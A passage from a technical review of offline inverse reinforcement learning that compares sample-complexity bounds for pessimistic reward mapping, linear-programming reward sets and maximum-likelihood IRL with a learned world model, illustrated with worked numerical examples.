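2. It lists the actions that the labels show the expert playing, and treats all others as avoided.
3. It puts these estimates into the reward mapping and subtracts a penalty b(s, a).

Suppose R led to y in 55% of tries. In the borderline case, the estimated transitions give R a reward of 1 − 0.45 = 0.55, which is higher than the true reward of 0.5. With b = 0.1, RLP's estimate is 0.45, below the true reward.

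The penalty has to be at least as large as the error in the expected next value, Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′). Zhao and colleagues derive it from Bernstein's inequality, which bounds how far an average strays by using the variance, where Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range. After n tries of an action, the penalty is a constant times

√(Var(V′) · ℓ / n) + H ℓ / n + (ε/H)(1 + √(ℓ / n)),

or the same constant times H if that is smaller. Var(V′) is the estimated variance of the next state's value. The factor ℓ is log(HSA/δ) times another logarithm that reflects the size of Θ.

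When the number of tries is large, the first term matters most. L always leads to x, so its next value never varies and the term is 0. For R, the next value is 1 or 0 with nearly equal probability, so the standard deviation is about 0.5. After 100 tries, the term is about 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the user had given x and y the same value, the term would also be 0 for R, because the next value would be the same wherever R led.

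RLP needs no penalty for mistakes in the second step because they can only lower the reward further. Every labeled action is one the expert really plays, so RLP may miss some of the expert's actions but never adds a false one. When it misses one, it wrongly subtracts a margin from the reward.

The theorems guarantee that some constant in front of the penalty works, but they don't give its value. Zhao and colleagues left empirical tests to future work, so they have no experiments that suggest one either.

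### Why an underestimate is safe to plan with

Let r be the true reward and r̂ a learned reward that never exceeds it. Write J(π; r) for the return that a policy π expects from the start under r, and J\* for the highest return possible under r. Suppose some policy π comes within ε̄ of J\*, and its returns under r and r̂ differ by at most ε. A planner then finds a policy π̂ that is within ε′ of optimal for r̂. Its true return satisfies

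J(π̂; r) ≥ J(π̂; r̂) ≥ J(π; r̂) − ε′ ≥ J(π; r) − ε − ε′ ≥ J\* − ε̄ − ε − ε′.

The first inequality holds because r is at least r̂ everywhere. The second holds because no policy, including π, outperforms π̂ by more than ε′ under r̂. The third holds because the two rewards are close on π, and the fourth because π is nearly optimal. So π̂ is within ε + ε′ + ε̄ of optimal under r. Zhao and colleagues state the bound with 2ε̄ because their proof uses an absolute difference, but one ε̄ is enough.

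The learned reward r̂ has to be accurate only along one good policy, and the expert's policy will do. Along π̂, the chain requires only that r̂ not be too high. Accuracy there would be hard to guarantee, because nobody knows in advance which states π̂ will visit.

An overestimate violates the first inequality. Suppose the true reward is the original one with c = 0.3, and the dataset contains a single try of R, which led to y. Without a penalty, the learner estimates that R always leads to y and computes c = 1 − 0 − 0.2 = 0.8. R then appears to be worth 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, compared with 1 for L. The planner chooses R, which actually earns 0.8, or 0.2 less than L. The expert's value is exactly right, so ε = 0 and the whole loss comes from the overestimate. After only one try, RLP's penalty would be so large that the planner would choose L.

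The planner in this argument works in the true environment. With only the dataset, it would have to plan using estimated transitions, and the proposition doesn't cover the error this adds.

The learned reward also might not make the expert optimal. Suppose the true c is 0.45, so R is worth 0.95, and the behaviour policy has tried R much more often than L. If the penalty is 0.1 for L and 0.02 for R, and all other errors are negligible, L looks worth 0.9 and R 0.93. The planner chooses R and loses 0.05, which is within the limit of 0.1. PIRLO's inclusion guarantee is stricter, because any reward it certifies makes the expert exactly optimal.

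### How many episodes are enough

RLP's guarantee depends on how well the behaviour policy covers the evaluation policy π. Let d_π and d_b be the occupancy measures of the two policies. Zhao and colleagues require

(1 / (HS)) · Σ d_π(s, a) / d_b(s, a) ≤ C\*,

where the sum runs over all steps, states and actions, and 0/0 counts as 0. This is the average form of the concentrability coefficient, in contrast to the largest ratio used in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

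Suppose again that the behaviour policy plays R at s one time in ten and otherwise follows the expert, and that the expert would play L in y. For the policy that plays R and then L, the ratio is 10 at (s, R), 10 at (y, L) and about 0.5 at (x, L). The sum is about 20.5, so dividing by HS = 6 gives an average of about 3.4, compared with a largest ratio of 10. For the expert's policy, the average is 0.36. Averaging doesn't help if π takes an action that the behaviour policy never takes, because a single infinite ratio makes the average infinite.

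With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of RLP's mapping is at most ε and no reward exceeds its exact counterpart, provided that the number of episodes is of order

H⁴SC\* log N / ε² + H²SC\* / (Δε).

This leaves out constants and further logarithms. N is the covering number of Θ, explained below. The second term includes the factor 1/Δ when the labels are actions sampled from the expert, where Δ is the smallest probability with which the expert plays any of its actions. If Δ had no lower limit, the expert might play some action so rarely that the labels would almost never show it. With yes-or-no labels, the second term does not include this factor. With either kind of label, the first term dominates once ε is small enough.

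The first term follows from adding up the penalties. After K episodes, an action with occupancy d_b appears about K d_b times, so its penalty is at most about H √(log N / (K d_b)). The error on π is the sum of the penalties weighted by d_π. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

Σ d_π / √d_b = Σ √d_π · √(d_π / d_b) ≤ √(Σ d_π) · √(Σ d_π / d_b) ≤ √H · √(HSC\*).

The total is √(H⁴SC\* log N / K), and setting this equal to ε gives the bound. The calculation uses only the sum of the ratios, so a condition on their average is sufficient. The algorithm does not use π, so the same output applies to every covered policy, with an accuracy that depends on that policy's C\*.

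The factor log N appears because the guarantee must hold for every V in Θ at once. For a single V fixed beforehand, errors in the transition probabilities partly cancel in the expected next value. If the user may choose V afterwards, V could happen to be high at exactly those states whose probabilities the learner overestimated. To handle this, the proof covers Θ with N representative value functions, so that every V in Θ is within ε/H of one of them. The factor log N is small if Θ contains only a few candidates, and is at most of order S, up to a logarithm, if Θ contains every possible V.

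Zhao and colleagues argue that Lindner and colleagues' published bound is missing a factor of S because its proof didn't cover all value functions at once.

When π is the expert's policy, one factor of H drops out, and the bound becomes H³SC\* log N / ε² plus terms that grow only as 1/ε. Because V is then the expert's value function, the variances of the next value at each step along the expert's path add up to the variance of the total return, which is at most of order H² if every reward is between −1 and 1. Bounding each step separately would give H³, since the variance at a single step can be of order H². Unlike the general bound, the smaller bound therefore requires every V and G in Θ to produce rewards in this range. The smaller bound no longer needs the assumption about Δ.

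For expert-only data, Zhao and colleagues set C\* = 1, which gives H³S log N / ε². This is correct for a deterministic expert. For an expert who mixes between m actions in every state, C\* can be as large as m under their definition, because it sums the ratios over all actions but divides only by the number of states and steps.

With H = 10, S = 20 and ε = 1 (a tenth of the largest possible return), the expert-only bound is about 10³ · 20 · 20 = 400,000 episodes if we approximate log N by S. Each value lies between −10 and 10, and covering that range to within 0.1 takes 100 points, so 20 states need 100²⁰ representatives, which makes log N about 92. Using 92 instead of 20 raises the bound to about 1.8 million episodes. At ε = 1, one of the terms that grow as 1/ε is also as large as the leading term, so 400,000 is only a rough guide.

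With online access, the learner can choose its own behaviour policy. Zhao and colleagues' online algorithm finds one whose average coefficient is about A for every policy, so A replaces C\* in the bound. They prove this only for ε below H⁻⁹(SA)⁻⁶, which is 10⁻²¹ for ten steps, 20 states and five actions.

### How few episodes any algorithm could need

A lower bound shows how much data every algorithm needs in the worst case. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) proves the simulator bound mentioned earlier, which is of order H³SA(log(1/δ) + S)/ε². The bound counts single transitions, and sampling every combination of state, action and step equally often matches it up to logarithmic factors.

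The S in the brackets comes from environments in which an action leads to about S next states with nearly equal probabilities, some slightly raised and the others slightly lowered in an unknown pattern. For any two sufficiently different patterns, some reward would reveal the difference, so a learner who must be right about every reward has to identify the pattern. The number of patterns grows exponentially with S, so identifying one takes information of order S. Each try provides information of order (ε/H)², so the learner needs on the order of H²S/ε² tries for each of the HSA combinations of state, action and step. The log(1/δ) comes from a second group of environments, in which one unknown action is slightly more likely than the others to reach a good state.

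Metelli and colleagues measure the largest error in any single reward, including rewards in states that no policy can reach. This is possible with a simulator, which can start in any state, but not with recorded trajectories. They left open which distance would suit trajectory data, and RLP's averaged metric is one answer.

Their upper bound also relies on the feasible set changing only slightly when the transition probabilities change slightly. They show that this can fail if the reward is restricted to depend only on the state, as is common in practice. Suppose the expert's action leads to state g with probability just above 1/2 and otherwise to state h, while the alternative leads to each with probability exactly 1/2. A feasible reward must then be at least as high at g as at h. If the learner estimates the first probability at just below 1/2, the reward must instead be at least as high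 at h as at g. The reward that gives 1 to g and −1 to h is then at distance 1 from the estimated set, however small the estimation error. The reward mapping doesn't restrict the reward in this way, so the problem doesn't arise for RLP.

For the offline setting, Zhao and colleagues prove that any algorithm whose mapping has error at most ε with probability at least 2/3, for every V and G, needs on the order of

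H²SC\* min{S, A} / ε²

episodes in the worst case. This holds even for algorithms that may overestimate the reward. When Θ contains every V and G, RLP's upper bound is H⁴S²C\* / ε², so the two differ by a factor of H² · S / min{S, A}. The part involving S disappears if there are at least as many actions as states, but most problems have far fewer. For H = 10, S = 20 and A = 5, the gap is 100 · 4 = 400.

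Zhao and colleagues attribute the min{S, A} factor to technicalities in their hard examples and leave open whether a better construction could replace it with S. The hidden patterns in the simulator proof suggest that one could, because they force a full factor of S there even with few actions. The sharper H³ bound for the expert's policy doesn't narrow the gap, because it covers a smaller Θ than the lower bound.

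*Reward Compatibility* gives a later offline bound, but for a different target, so it doesn't settle the question either. It does show that the amount of data needed depends in the same way on how many rewards the learner must get right, with order S for a single reward and order S² for an arbitrary set.

### Is inverse reinforcement learning harder than reinforcement learning?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that IRL is, in a certain sense, "not much harder than standard RL". The natural comparison is offline reinforcement learning, where the learner knows the rewards and uses a fixed dataset to look for a good policy. According to *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), the smallest achievable error after n episodes is of order √(H³SC\*/n), where C\* is the largest ratio, so reaching error ε requires on the order of H³SC\*/ε²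 episodes, and that many are enough. A similar result holds in the discounted setting, with 1/(1 − γ) in place of the horizon, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a pessimistic algorithm achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors.

The table compares the bounds for H = 10, S = 20, A = 5, C\* = 1 and ε = 1, without constants or logarithms.

| Problem | Order of the bound | Amount of data |
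|---|---|---|
| Offline RL, necessary and sufficient | H³SC\*/ε² | 20,000 episodes |
| Offline IRL, lower bound | H²SC\* min{S, A}/ε² | 10,000 episodes |
| RLP, expert-only data | H³S²/ε² | 400,000 episodes |
| RLP, any covered policy | H⁴S²C\*/ε² | 4,000,000 episodes |
| IRL with a simulator, necessary and sufficient | H³S²A/ε² | 2,000,000 transitions |

ε means something different in the simulator row, so its two million transitions can't be compared directly with RLP's 200,000 episodes, which contain the same number. In the simulator row, ε limits the error in each single reward, on a scale from −1 to 1, so ε = 1 permits very large errors. Reward errors can add up over ten steps, and Metelli and colleagues show that a reward error of ε guarantees a planning error of order Hε. Getting a planning error of about 1 through this bound requires ε of about 0.1, which takes 200 million transitions.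 The simulator's guarantee holds for every state and action, though, while RLP's holds only for policies that the data cover.

RLP with expert-only data needs a factor of S more data than offline RL, and this factor comes entirely from log N. In offline RL, the reward is known, so the learner needs accurate expected values for essentially one value function. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that offline RL can succeed with far fewer samples than are needed to estimate the transition probabilities reliably. RLP needs a good estimate of those probabilities because it has to be accurate for every V that a user might choose. If the user is considering only a few candidates for V, the extra factor nearly disappears.

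In terms of data, "not much harder" is fair for small Θ and somewhat generous for the full Θ, where the known upper bound is S times larger. When min{S, A} is below H, we can't tell from the lower bounds whether the inverse problem is harder at all, because the proven minimum in the table is smaller for offline IRL than for offline RL.

The comparison also leaves out the fact that many rewards fit the same behaviour, which is what made IRL look hard in the first place. With RLP, the user has to resolve that ambiguity by supplying V and G. An offline RL algorithm returns a ready-to-use policy, whereas RLP returns a rule for computing rewards from information about the expert that the user may not have.

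### States nobody visited and actions nobody tried

RLP uses the older definition of feasibility, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge is stronger than the usual definition of an optimal policy. The objection from Lazzati and colleagues therefore applies to it, that no dataset can show what the expert would do in states that nobody reaches.

The averaged metric addresses part of this objection. If π is the expert's policy, y has weight 0, so errors in its rewards don't count and RLP doesn't need data on what the expert would do there. If π starts with R, those errors do count, but then the assumption on C\* requires the behaviour policy to visit y, and the dataset contains expert labels for it. Collecting those labels may be difficult, because someone has to ask the expert about situations the expert would have avoided.

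The other part of the objection is that the older definition excludes rewards that might be the true one. One is the earlier variant in which R in y has reward 0.1 but the expert would still play L there. The reward mapping can't produce this reward, but it can produce the same one with 0.1 lowered to 0, which is just as safe to plan with. The lowered reward never exceeds the true reward, and the expert earns 1 under both, so the chain of inequalities applies with ε = 0. In general, if an action beats the expert's in an unvisited state, one can lower its reward until it no longer does, without reducing the expert's return or making planning less safe. The exclusion therefore does no harm as long as the agent starts where the expert did.

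For actions that nobody tried, RLP has no observed next states, so it uses 0 as the expected next value and subtracts the maximum penalty. The learned reward is V(s) minus both the margin and a constant multiple of H. In the example with expert-only data and V(s) = 1, action R at s gets a reward of at most −1, because the constant must be at least about 1 for the guarantee to hold. The reward would be the same whether R always led to x or always led to y.

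This number reflects only the action's absence from the data and contains no information about R. Two untried actions in the same state get the same reward unless the user gives them different margins, even if one is harmless and the other disastrous. As long as the penalty on the expert's action is small, an untried action always gets a lower immediate reward than the expert's. Lazzati and colleagues found the same pattern in the rewards that can be certified from expert-only data. In both cases, a planner that uses the learned reward will stay close to the recorded behaviour, which is safe in the environment where the data come from. Zhao and colleagues also have a theorem on using learned rewards in other environments, but it applies only if the new environment is similar enough to the old one.

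The guarantee allows even less informative rewards. With expert-only data, changing R's reward from −1 to −100 would leave the error on the expert's policy unchanged, and the reward would still be an underestimate. The bound of 400,000 episodes is therefore a bound on the data needed to get the rewards right along the expert's path. The reward of any other action is informative only if the behaviour policy has tried that action, and the relevant C\* is then that of a policy that takes it.

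## Recovering a set of rewards by linear programming

RLP requires the user to supply a value function and a set of margins, which it turns into a reward. It may be easier to state a goal, such as separating the expert from a poor policy as widely as possible, and have an algorithm search the feasible rewards for the one that best meets it. This search is much easier if the set of feasible rewards is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. RLP's nonlinear penalty makes the set non-convex. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*, keep it convex by estimating it with only linear constraints. They consider discounted MDPs with rewards between −1 and 1 and a dataset of only expert trajectories.

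### Two linear programs for one decision problem

A linear program maximises or minimises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. Solving a discounted MDP is one such problem. Let μ(s) be the probability of starting in state s, and choose a number V(s) for each state so as to

minimise (1 − γ) Σ μ(s) V(s)

subject to V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every s and a.

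The constraints force V(s) to be at least the return of any policy starting from s. The optimal values satisfy these constraints, so the minimum is 1 − γ times the highest possible return.

Every linear program has a partner, its dual. Here the dual searches over occupancy measures d, in which a visit at time t has weight (1 − γ)γ^t, so that all the weights sum to 1:

maximise Σ r(s, a) d(s, a)

subject to Σ d(s′, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) d(s, a) for every s′, and d ≥ 0.

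In this equation, the visits to s′ equal the starts there plus the arrivals from elsewhere. With this weighting, every return lies between −1 and 1, so the returns of two policies differ by at most 2.

Write G(s, a) for the amount by which V(s) exceeds the right-hand side of its constraint. Multiplying each G(s, a) by d(s, a), summing and applying the balance equation gives

(1 − γ) Σ μ(s) V(s) − Σ r(s, a) d(s, a) = Σ G(s, a) d(s, a).

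The left-hand side is the duality gap, which is never negative. The expert's occupancy d_e is optimal exactly when some V makes the gap zero, which requires G = 0 at every pair the expert visits. This is the earlier recipe for feasible rewards, with G as the margin. The expert needs to be optimal only from the start, as in Lazzati and colleagues' definition. The conditions are linear in r and V together, so the feasible set is a polyhedron.

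In a problem with one state and two actions, a and b, where the expert always plays a, the constraints are (1 − γ)V ≥ r(a) and (1 − γ)V ≥ r(b). The duality gap is zero when (1 − γ)V = r(a), so the feasible rewards are those with r(a) ≥ r(b).

### Rescaling by the expert's occupancy

The learner knows neither P nor d_e. Estimating P(s′ | s, a) means dividing one count by another, which is unreliable for rare pairs. Kim and colleagues avoid the division by changing variables. They replace d with the ratio w(s, a) = d(s, a) / d_e(s, a), setting w to 0 where d_e is 0, and they replace r with u(s, a) = r(s, a) d_e(s, a). The objective becomes Σ u(s, a) w(s, a), and the balance equation becomes

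Σ d_e(s′, a) w(s′, a) − γ Σ d_e(s, a, s′) w(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s′),

where d_e(s, a, s′) is the weight of the moves from s to s′ under a. The learner can estimate both kinds of weight by averaging discounted counts over the N trajectories. The expert's own w is 1 at every pair it visits.

The technique comes from offline reinforcement learning. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), it is appealing there because the data need to cover only an optimal policy, though an early version needed on the order of 1/ε⁶ samples. *Revisiting the Linear-Programming Framework for Offline RL with General Function Approximation* (Ozdaglar, Pattathil and colleagues, 2022) replaced the earlier regularisation with constraints and reduced this to 1/ε².

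With estimated weights, the balance equation no longer holds exactly, even for the expert. Kim and colleagues therefore allow a violation of up to ε_x. In their experiments they limit the sum of the absolute violations over all states. The estimated set then contains every u for which some V satisfies three conditions, with hats marking estimates:

1. (1 − γ) Σ μ(s) V(s) + ε_x · max |V(s)| − Σ u(s, a) ≤ ε_g
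2. d̂_e(s, a) V(s) − γ Σ d̂_e(s, a, s′) V(s′) ≥ u(s, a) for every s and a
3. −d̂_e(s, a) ≤ u(s, a) ≤ d̂_e(s, a) for every s and a

The first condition limits the duality gap to ε_g, the second is the rescaled constraint on V, and the third keeps rewards between −1 and 1. The learned reward is u(s, a) / d̂_e(s, a), or 0 for a state-action pair that doesn't occur in the data. If the user writes the reward and the value function as weighted sums of k features, the program stays linear, and the computation it requires grows with k instead of the number of state-action pairs.

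### What the theorem guarantees

The main guarantee, Theorem 3.3, compares the expert with every policy that visits each pair at most B times as often as the expert does. With probability at least 1 − 3δ, none of these competitors beats the expert by more than ε under a reward from the estimated set, where

ε = ε_g + (1 + B)γ^H + (1 − γ^H) √(2 ln(1/δ) / N) + B(1 − γ^H) √(2SA ln(2/δ) / N).

Here H is the length of the recorded trajectories. The process never ends, so the data omit everything after step H, and (1 + B)γ^H bounds the effect of that truncation. The third term is the sampling error in the expert's return. The fourth is the same error for the competitors, whose ratios w can magnify it by a factor of up to B.

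For 100 state-action pairs, B = 10 and δ = 0.05, reducing the fourth term to 0.1 takes about 7.4 million trajectories. The table shows the terms at that sample size with γ = 0.95.

| Term | H = 20 | H = 92 |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation, (1 + B)γ^H | 3.9 | 0.098 |
| Sampling error, expert | 0.0006 | 0.0009 |
| Sampling error, competitors | 0.064 | 0.099 |

Kim and colleagues' experiment uses γ = 0.95 and trajectories of 20 steps. At that length, the truncation term alone exceeds 2, the largest possible gap, so the bound guarantees nothing, however many trajectories are available. Trajectories need 92 steps to bring this term below 0.1, and the full bound is then about 0.2 plus ε_g. Because the failure probability is 3δ rather than δ, the guarantee holds with probability 85%, not 95%.

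Part of the 7.4 million comes from a loose step in the proof. A union bound over 2^100 extreme cases gives ln(2^100/δ), about 72, under the square root, and the proof replaces this term with the larger 100 · ln(2/δ), about 369. With the original term, 1.4 million trajectories are enough.

Raising B admits more competing policies, but the amount of data required grows as B². If the rarest state-action pair the expert visits has weight 0.001, admitting every policy that stays within the visited pairs requires B = 1,000, which raises the data requirement from 7.4 million to 74 billion.

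The user chooses the parameter ε_g. A smaller value tightens the guarantee but also shrinks the set. The set always contains the zero reward, and at ε_g = 0 it may contain nothing else. The theorem allows this because it only limits how suboptimal the expert can be under a learned reward. It doesn't guarantee that the true reward is in the set or close to it.

The term ε_x · max |V(s)| makes this a practical problem. Suppose the 100 pairs come from 20 states and 5 actions. Even with 7.4 million trajectories, each long enough that truncation doesn't matter, the proof's choice of ε_x is about 0.43. A reward whose long-run value reaches 5 in some visited state, a quarter of the maximum of 20, then needs an ε_g of about 2.1, but the theorem is useless when ε_g is above 2. A smaller ε_g admits only scaled-down rewards, for which an error of 0.2 may be larger than any difference between policies.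 *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, a follow-up that shares two authors, fixes the scale by requiring rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1.

### A test with one state

For a pair that never occurs in the data, every term in the second condition is 0. The condition becomes 0 ≥ 0, so it does not restrict actions the expert avoids. The one-state problem shows how much this matters, through a calculation that Kim and colleagues do not make.

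The reward r(a) = −1, r(b) = 0 is not feasible, because the expert always plays a even though b is better by 1. If we ignore truncation, u(a) = −1 and u(b) = 0. With V = −1/(1 − γ), the second condition holds for a because (1 − γ)V = −1, and it holds trivially for b. The left side of the first condition is −1 + ε_x/(1 − γ) + 1 = ε_x/(1 − γ), so the estimated set contains this reward whenever ε_g ≥ ε_x/(1 − γ).

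With γ = 0.9, a million trajectories of 100 steps, B = 1 and δ = 0.05, ε_x is about 0.008, so ε_g = 0.081 is enough. Always playing b then beats the expert by 1, although by the theorem no competitor should beat it by more than 0.09. More data don't help, because the required ε_g shrinks along with ε_x. A stricter ε_g doesn't help either, because as long as ε_x is below 1 − γ, the set contains exactly the rewards with |r(a)| ≤ ε_g(1 − γ)/ε_x. A positive and a negative reward of the same size are therefore either both in the set or both outside it.

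The error seems to be in the change of variables. Kim and colleagues state that the rescaled balance equation is equivalent to the original for any d, and cite Ozdaglar and colleagues for the proof. But for the policy that always plays b, w is 0 at both actions, because the expert never plays b. The left side of the rescaled equation is then 0, while the left side of the original is 1 − γ. The equivalence holds only for competitors that stay within the pairs the expert visits. Neither the theorem nor its proof includes that restriction, and the limit B doesn't impose it, because a ratio of 0 satisfies any limit.

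In offline reinforcement learning the same step is less risky, because only an optimal policy matters and the data are assumed to cover it. In IRL, the expert is optimal only if no other policy has a higher return, including policies that do things the expert never did.

With the restriction added, the theorem is vacuous for a deterministic expert, because the only policy that stays within the pairs such an expert visits is the expert's own. This fits Lazzati and colleagues' negative result that demonstrations from a deterministic expert could certify very little.

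The theorem is informative when the expert varies its actions. Suppose the expert plays b 5% of the time and B is at least 20, so that the theorem also applies to the policy that always plays b. With ε = 0.02, it implies 0.95 · (r(b) − r(a)) ≤ 0.02, so b can be better than a by at most about 0.021. Comparing the expert with the policy that always plays a gives 0.05 · (r(a) − r(b)) ≤ 0.02, so a can be better than b by at most 0.4. Kim and colleagues leave datasets from arbitrary sampling policies to future work. Such data could cover actions missing from the expert's demonstrations without requiring the expert to make mistakes.

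### Choosing a reward that separates the expert from others

Kim and colleagues call a reward degenerate if it fits the expert but doesn't separate the expert from other policies. The zero reward is the simplest case. More generally, if G is 0 at a state-action pair the expert avoids, taking that action may not lower the return, so the reward gives a planner no basis for choosing the expert's action instead.

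Their remedy uses a policy that is probably poor, such as one that picks actions uniformly at random. The learner estimates its occupancy d̂_sub from sampled trajectories and selects the reward in the set that maximises

Σ r(s, a) (d̂_e(s, a) − d̂_sub(s, a)).

This is again a linear program. In the one-state problem, the difference in occupancy is 1/2 for a and −1/2 for b, so the program makes r(a) as large as the set allows. This rules out the bad reward with r(a) = −1 from the test.

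The selection program also leaves r(b) free, because u(b) is 0 whatever r(b) is. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, maximising the gap sets r(b) to −1. The same happens to every pair that the random policy visits and the expert doesn't. On those pairs, the recovered reward resembles the uninformative reward that penalises every action except the expert's. Beating a random policy is also a much weaker condition than being optimal.

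The follow-up uses the same selection rule and adds another remedy, a minimum margin m for every state-action pair that no demonstrator visited. Without the margin, non-negative rewards that sum to 1 are feasible in the one-state problem if r(a) ≥ 1/2, which still admits the degenerate reward of 1/2 for each action. With m = 0.2, the condition becomes r(a) ≥ r(b) + 0.2, so r(a) must be at least 0.6. If one demonstrator is exactly optimal, this margin means that a policy with 30% of its occupancy on unvisited pairs loses at least 0.3 · 0.2 = 0.06.

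This margin fixes the problem found in the one-state test, but only because the program uses the exact transition probabilities. For unknown environments, the follow-up's offline algorithm enforces the constraint on V only at state-action pairs in the data. Using the margin also means assuming that unvisited actions are worse, which demonstrations can't verify.

### Adding pairwise comparisons

People can often say which of two trajectories they prefer, even if they can't demonstrate the task well. A trajectory's total reward is linear in r, so each preference adds a linear constraint. If someone prefers trajectory 1 to trajectory 2, Kim and colleagues require the learned return of trajectory 2 to exceed that of trajectory 1 by at most ε_r. Rewards that satisfy both these constraints and those from the demonstrations fit both kinds of data.

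With ε_r ≥ 0, the zero reward satisfies every comparison, so comparisons alone don't prevent degeneracy. A negative ε_r prevents it by requiring the preferred trajectory to be strictly better. Alternatively, people can report how strongly they prefer one trajectory, and the required difference grows with the strength of the preference. Either approach can leave no feasible reward if the answers conflict.

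The constraints don't require a model of how preferences become answers. The usual alternative, maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the chance of preferring one trajectory rises smoothly with its advantage in return. Kim and colleagues construct a case where maximum likelihood fails. People always prefer the third of three actions to the second and the second to the first, and nobody compares the first with the third. If comparisons of the first two actions outnumber those of the last two by more than about 40 to 1, maximum likelihood with bounded rewards ranks the second action highest. The linear constraints need only one comparison of the last two to rank them correctly, provided ε_r is negative. A single wrong answer would have just as much influence, which is why the method allows slack.

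Theorem 4.1 bounds the probability that a reward that fits N_q comparisons violates a new one. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most √(ln(1/δ) / (2N_q)). For 1,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05, the bound is 3.9%.

The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to a single reward, which is valid only if the user fixed that reward before seeing the comparisons. For example, in a problem with one state and a million actions, 1,000 comparisons involve at most 2,000 of the actions. A reward that ranks those 2,000 correctly and all the others in reverse fits every recorded comparison but violates almost every new one. A valid bound for rewards chosen from the data would have to depend on the number of state-action pairs. The proof of Theorem 3.3 applies the inequality in the same way, but correcting it changes the bound little. The rounding in the fourth term leaves enough room for the correction,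 and the third term rises only from 0.0009 to about 0.004 in the example with H = 92.

### The experiments

Kim and colleagues tested their methods on random MDPs with 10 states and 2 actions, with 200 runs for each sample size. The better action always had reward 1.0 and the other 0.9. The expert chose the better action with probability only 0.52 in every state. For the programs that use only demonstrations, a third of the trajectories came from the uniform policy and were used to estimate d̂_sub. Kim and colleagues scored each learned reward by comparing the optimal occupancy under it with the optimal occupancy under the true reward.

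The linear programs generally did better than a maximum-likelihood method that assumes a softmax expert. Reducing ε_g from 0.01/√N to 0.001/√N improved the results, as did replacing the uniform trajectories with comparisons. Comparisons with a reported strength helped more than those with only a choice.

These results don't test Theorem 3.3. With the experiment's B = 100 and 20 steps, the truncation term is about 36. The problem with untried actions doesn't arise either, since this expert takes both actions regularly. The expert loses 0.48 · 0.1 = 0.048 under the true reward, but with 100 trajectories the largest ε_g in any of the programs is 0.01. The set can therefore contain a scaled-down copy of the true reward, but not the true reward itself. The selection step is probably what identifies the better action, since it favours the action that the expert takes slightly more often than the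 uniform policy does.

The follow-up tests the exact version of the constraints on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals. Each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal, so all were clearly suboptimal. Going from 1 to 20 demonstrators reduced the loss of the truly optimal policy under the learned reward from 0.389 to 0.043, averaged over 20 random maps. The loss fell only from 0.564 to 0.550 for a maximum-entropy baseline, which fits one reward to the pooled data by maximum likelihood.

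## Maximum likelihood with a learned model of the environment

Kim and colleagues' linear programs use only the expert's trajectories as data about the environment, so they can't restrict the rewards of actions the expert never takes. In *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024) add a second dataset of transitions, which need not come from the expert, and fit a model of the environment to it. They also assume more about the expert, namely that it chooses actions at random with probabilities that depend on the actions' long-run values. Their maximum likelihood method, Offline ML-IRL, first appeared in 2023 and looks for the reward that makes the recorded choices most probable.

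### A planning problem inside a fitting problem

The learner first estimates the transition probabilities from the second dataset. Call the estimate P̂. For a candidate reward r with parameters θ, it then computes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + U(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

This softmax policy maximises the discounted reward plus an entropy bonus, which rewards acting unpredictably. The penalty U is zero or negative, and becomes more negative as the model's uncertainty at (s, a) grows. Planning with U makes the policy avoid regions that the transition data cover poorly.

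This planning problem sits inside a fitting problem, which is to choose θ to maximise the expected log-likelihood of the expert's actions,

L(θ) = E[Σ γ^t ln π(a_t | s_t)].

In the running example, rewards around 1 are small next to the entropy bonus, and a softmax expert would play L at s only 50.3% of the time. Multiplying every reward by ten gives a clearer case. L in x now earns 10, and c = 3. Without discounting, V(x) is about 10, and V(y) is ln 2, or 0.69, all from the entropy bonus. L at s is worth 10 and R is worth 3 + (10 + 0.69)/2 = 8.35, so the expert plays L 84% of the time.

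A learner who knows everything except c can infer from the 84% that c = 3. If the expert always played L, the learner could conclude only that c ≤ 5.

### What an error in the model does to the likelihood

The expert acted in the real environment, but the learner computes π in the estimated one. Zeng and colleagues separate the effect of this mismatch from the rest of the likelihood. Since ln π = Q − V, the log-likelihood of a trajectory is a discounted sum of Q(s, a) − V(s). Each Q contains the value that the model predicts for the next state, and the next term subtracts the value of the state that actually followed. If the model were exact, these would cancel on average, leaving only the rewards and the value of the starting state. Otherwise there is a remainder:

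L(θ) = L̂(θ) + (γ / (1 − γ)) · Σ d_e(s, a) Σ V(s′) (P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a))

L̂(θ) = E[Σ γ^t (r(s_t, a_t) + U(s_t, a_t))] − E[V(s_0)].

Here d_e is the expert's occupancy measure. The learner maximises the surrogate L̂ instead of L because L̂ has a simple gradient.

Suppose the learner estimates that R leads to y with probability 0.55 instead of 0.5. The values of x and y differ by 9.3 and the expert plays R 16% of the time, so the surrogate exceeds the true log-likelihood by 0.16 · 0.05 · 9.3, or about 0.075.

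In general, the difference between L and L̂ is at most γC_v/(1 − γ) times the L1 error of the model, averaged over the pairs the expert visits. The factor C_v bounds the size of V. It equals (C_r + C_u + ln A)/(1 − γ), where C_r and C_u are the largest absolute values of the reward and the penalty, and ln A is the largest possible entropy bonus per step.

### How many transitions are enough

Let θ\* maximise L and θ̂ maximise L̂. Theorem 1 of Zeng and colleagues applies the bound on the difference at both points, which gives L(θ\*) − L(θ̂) ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the transition dataset contains at least

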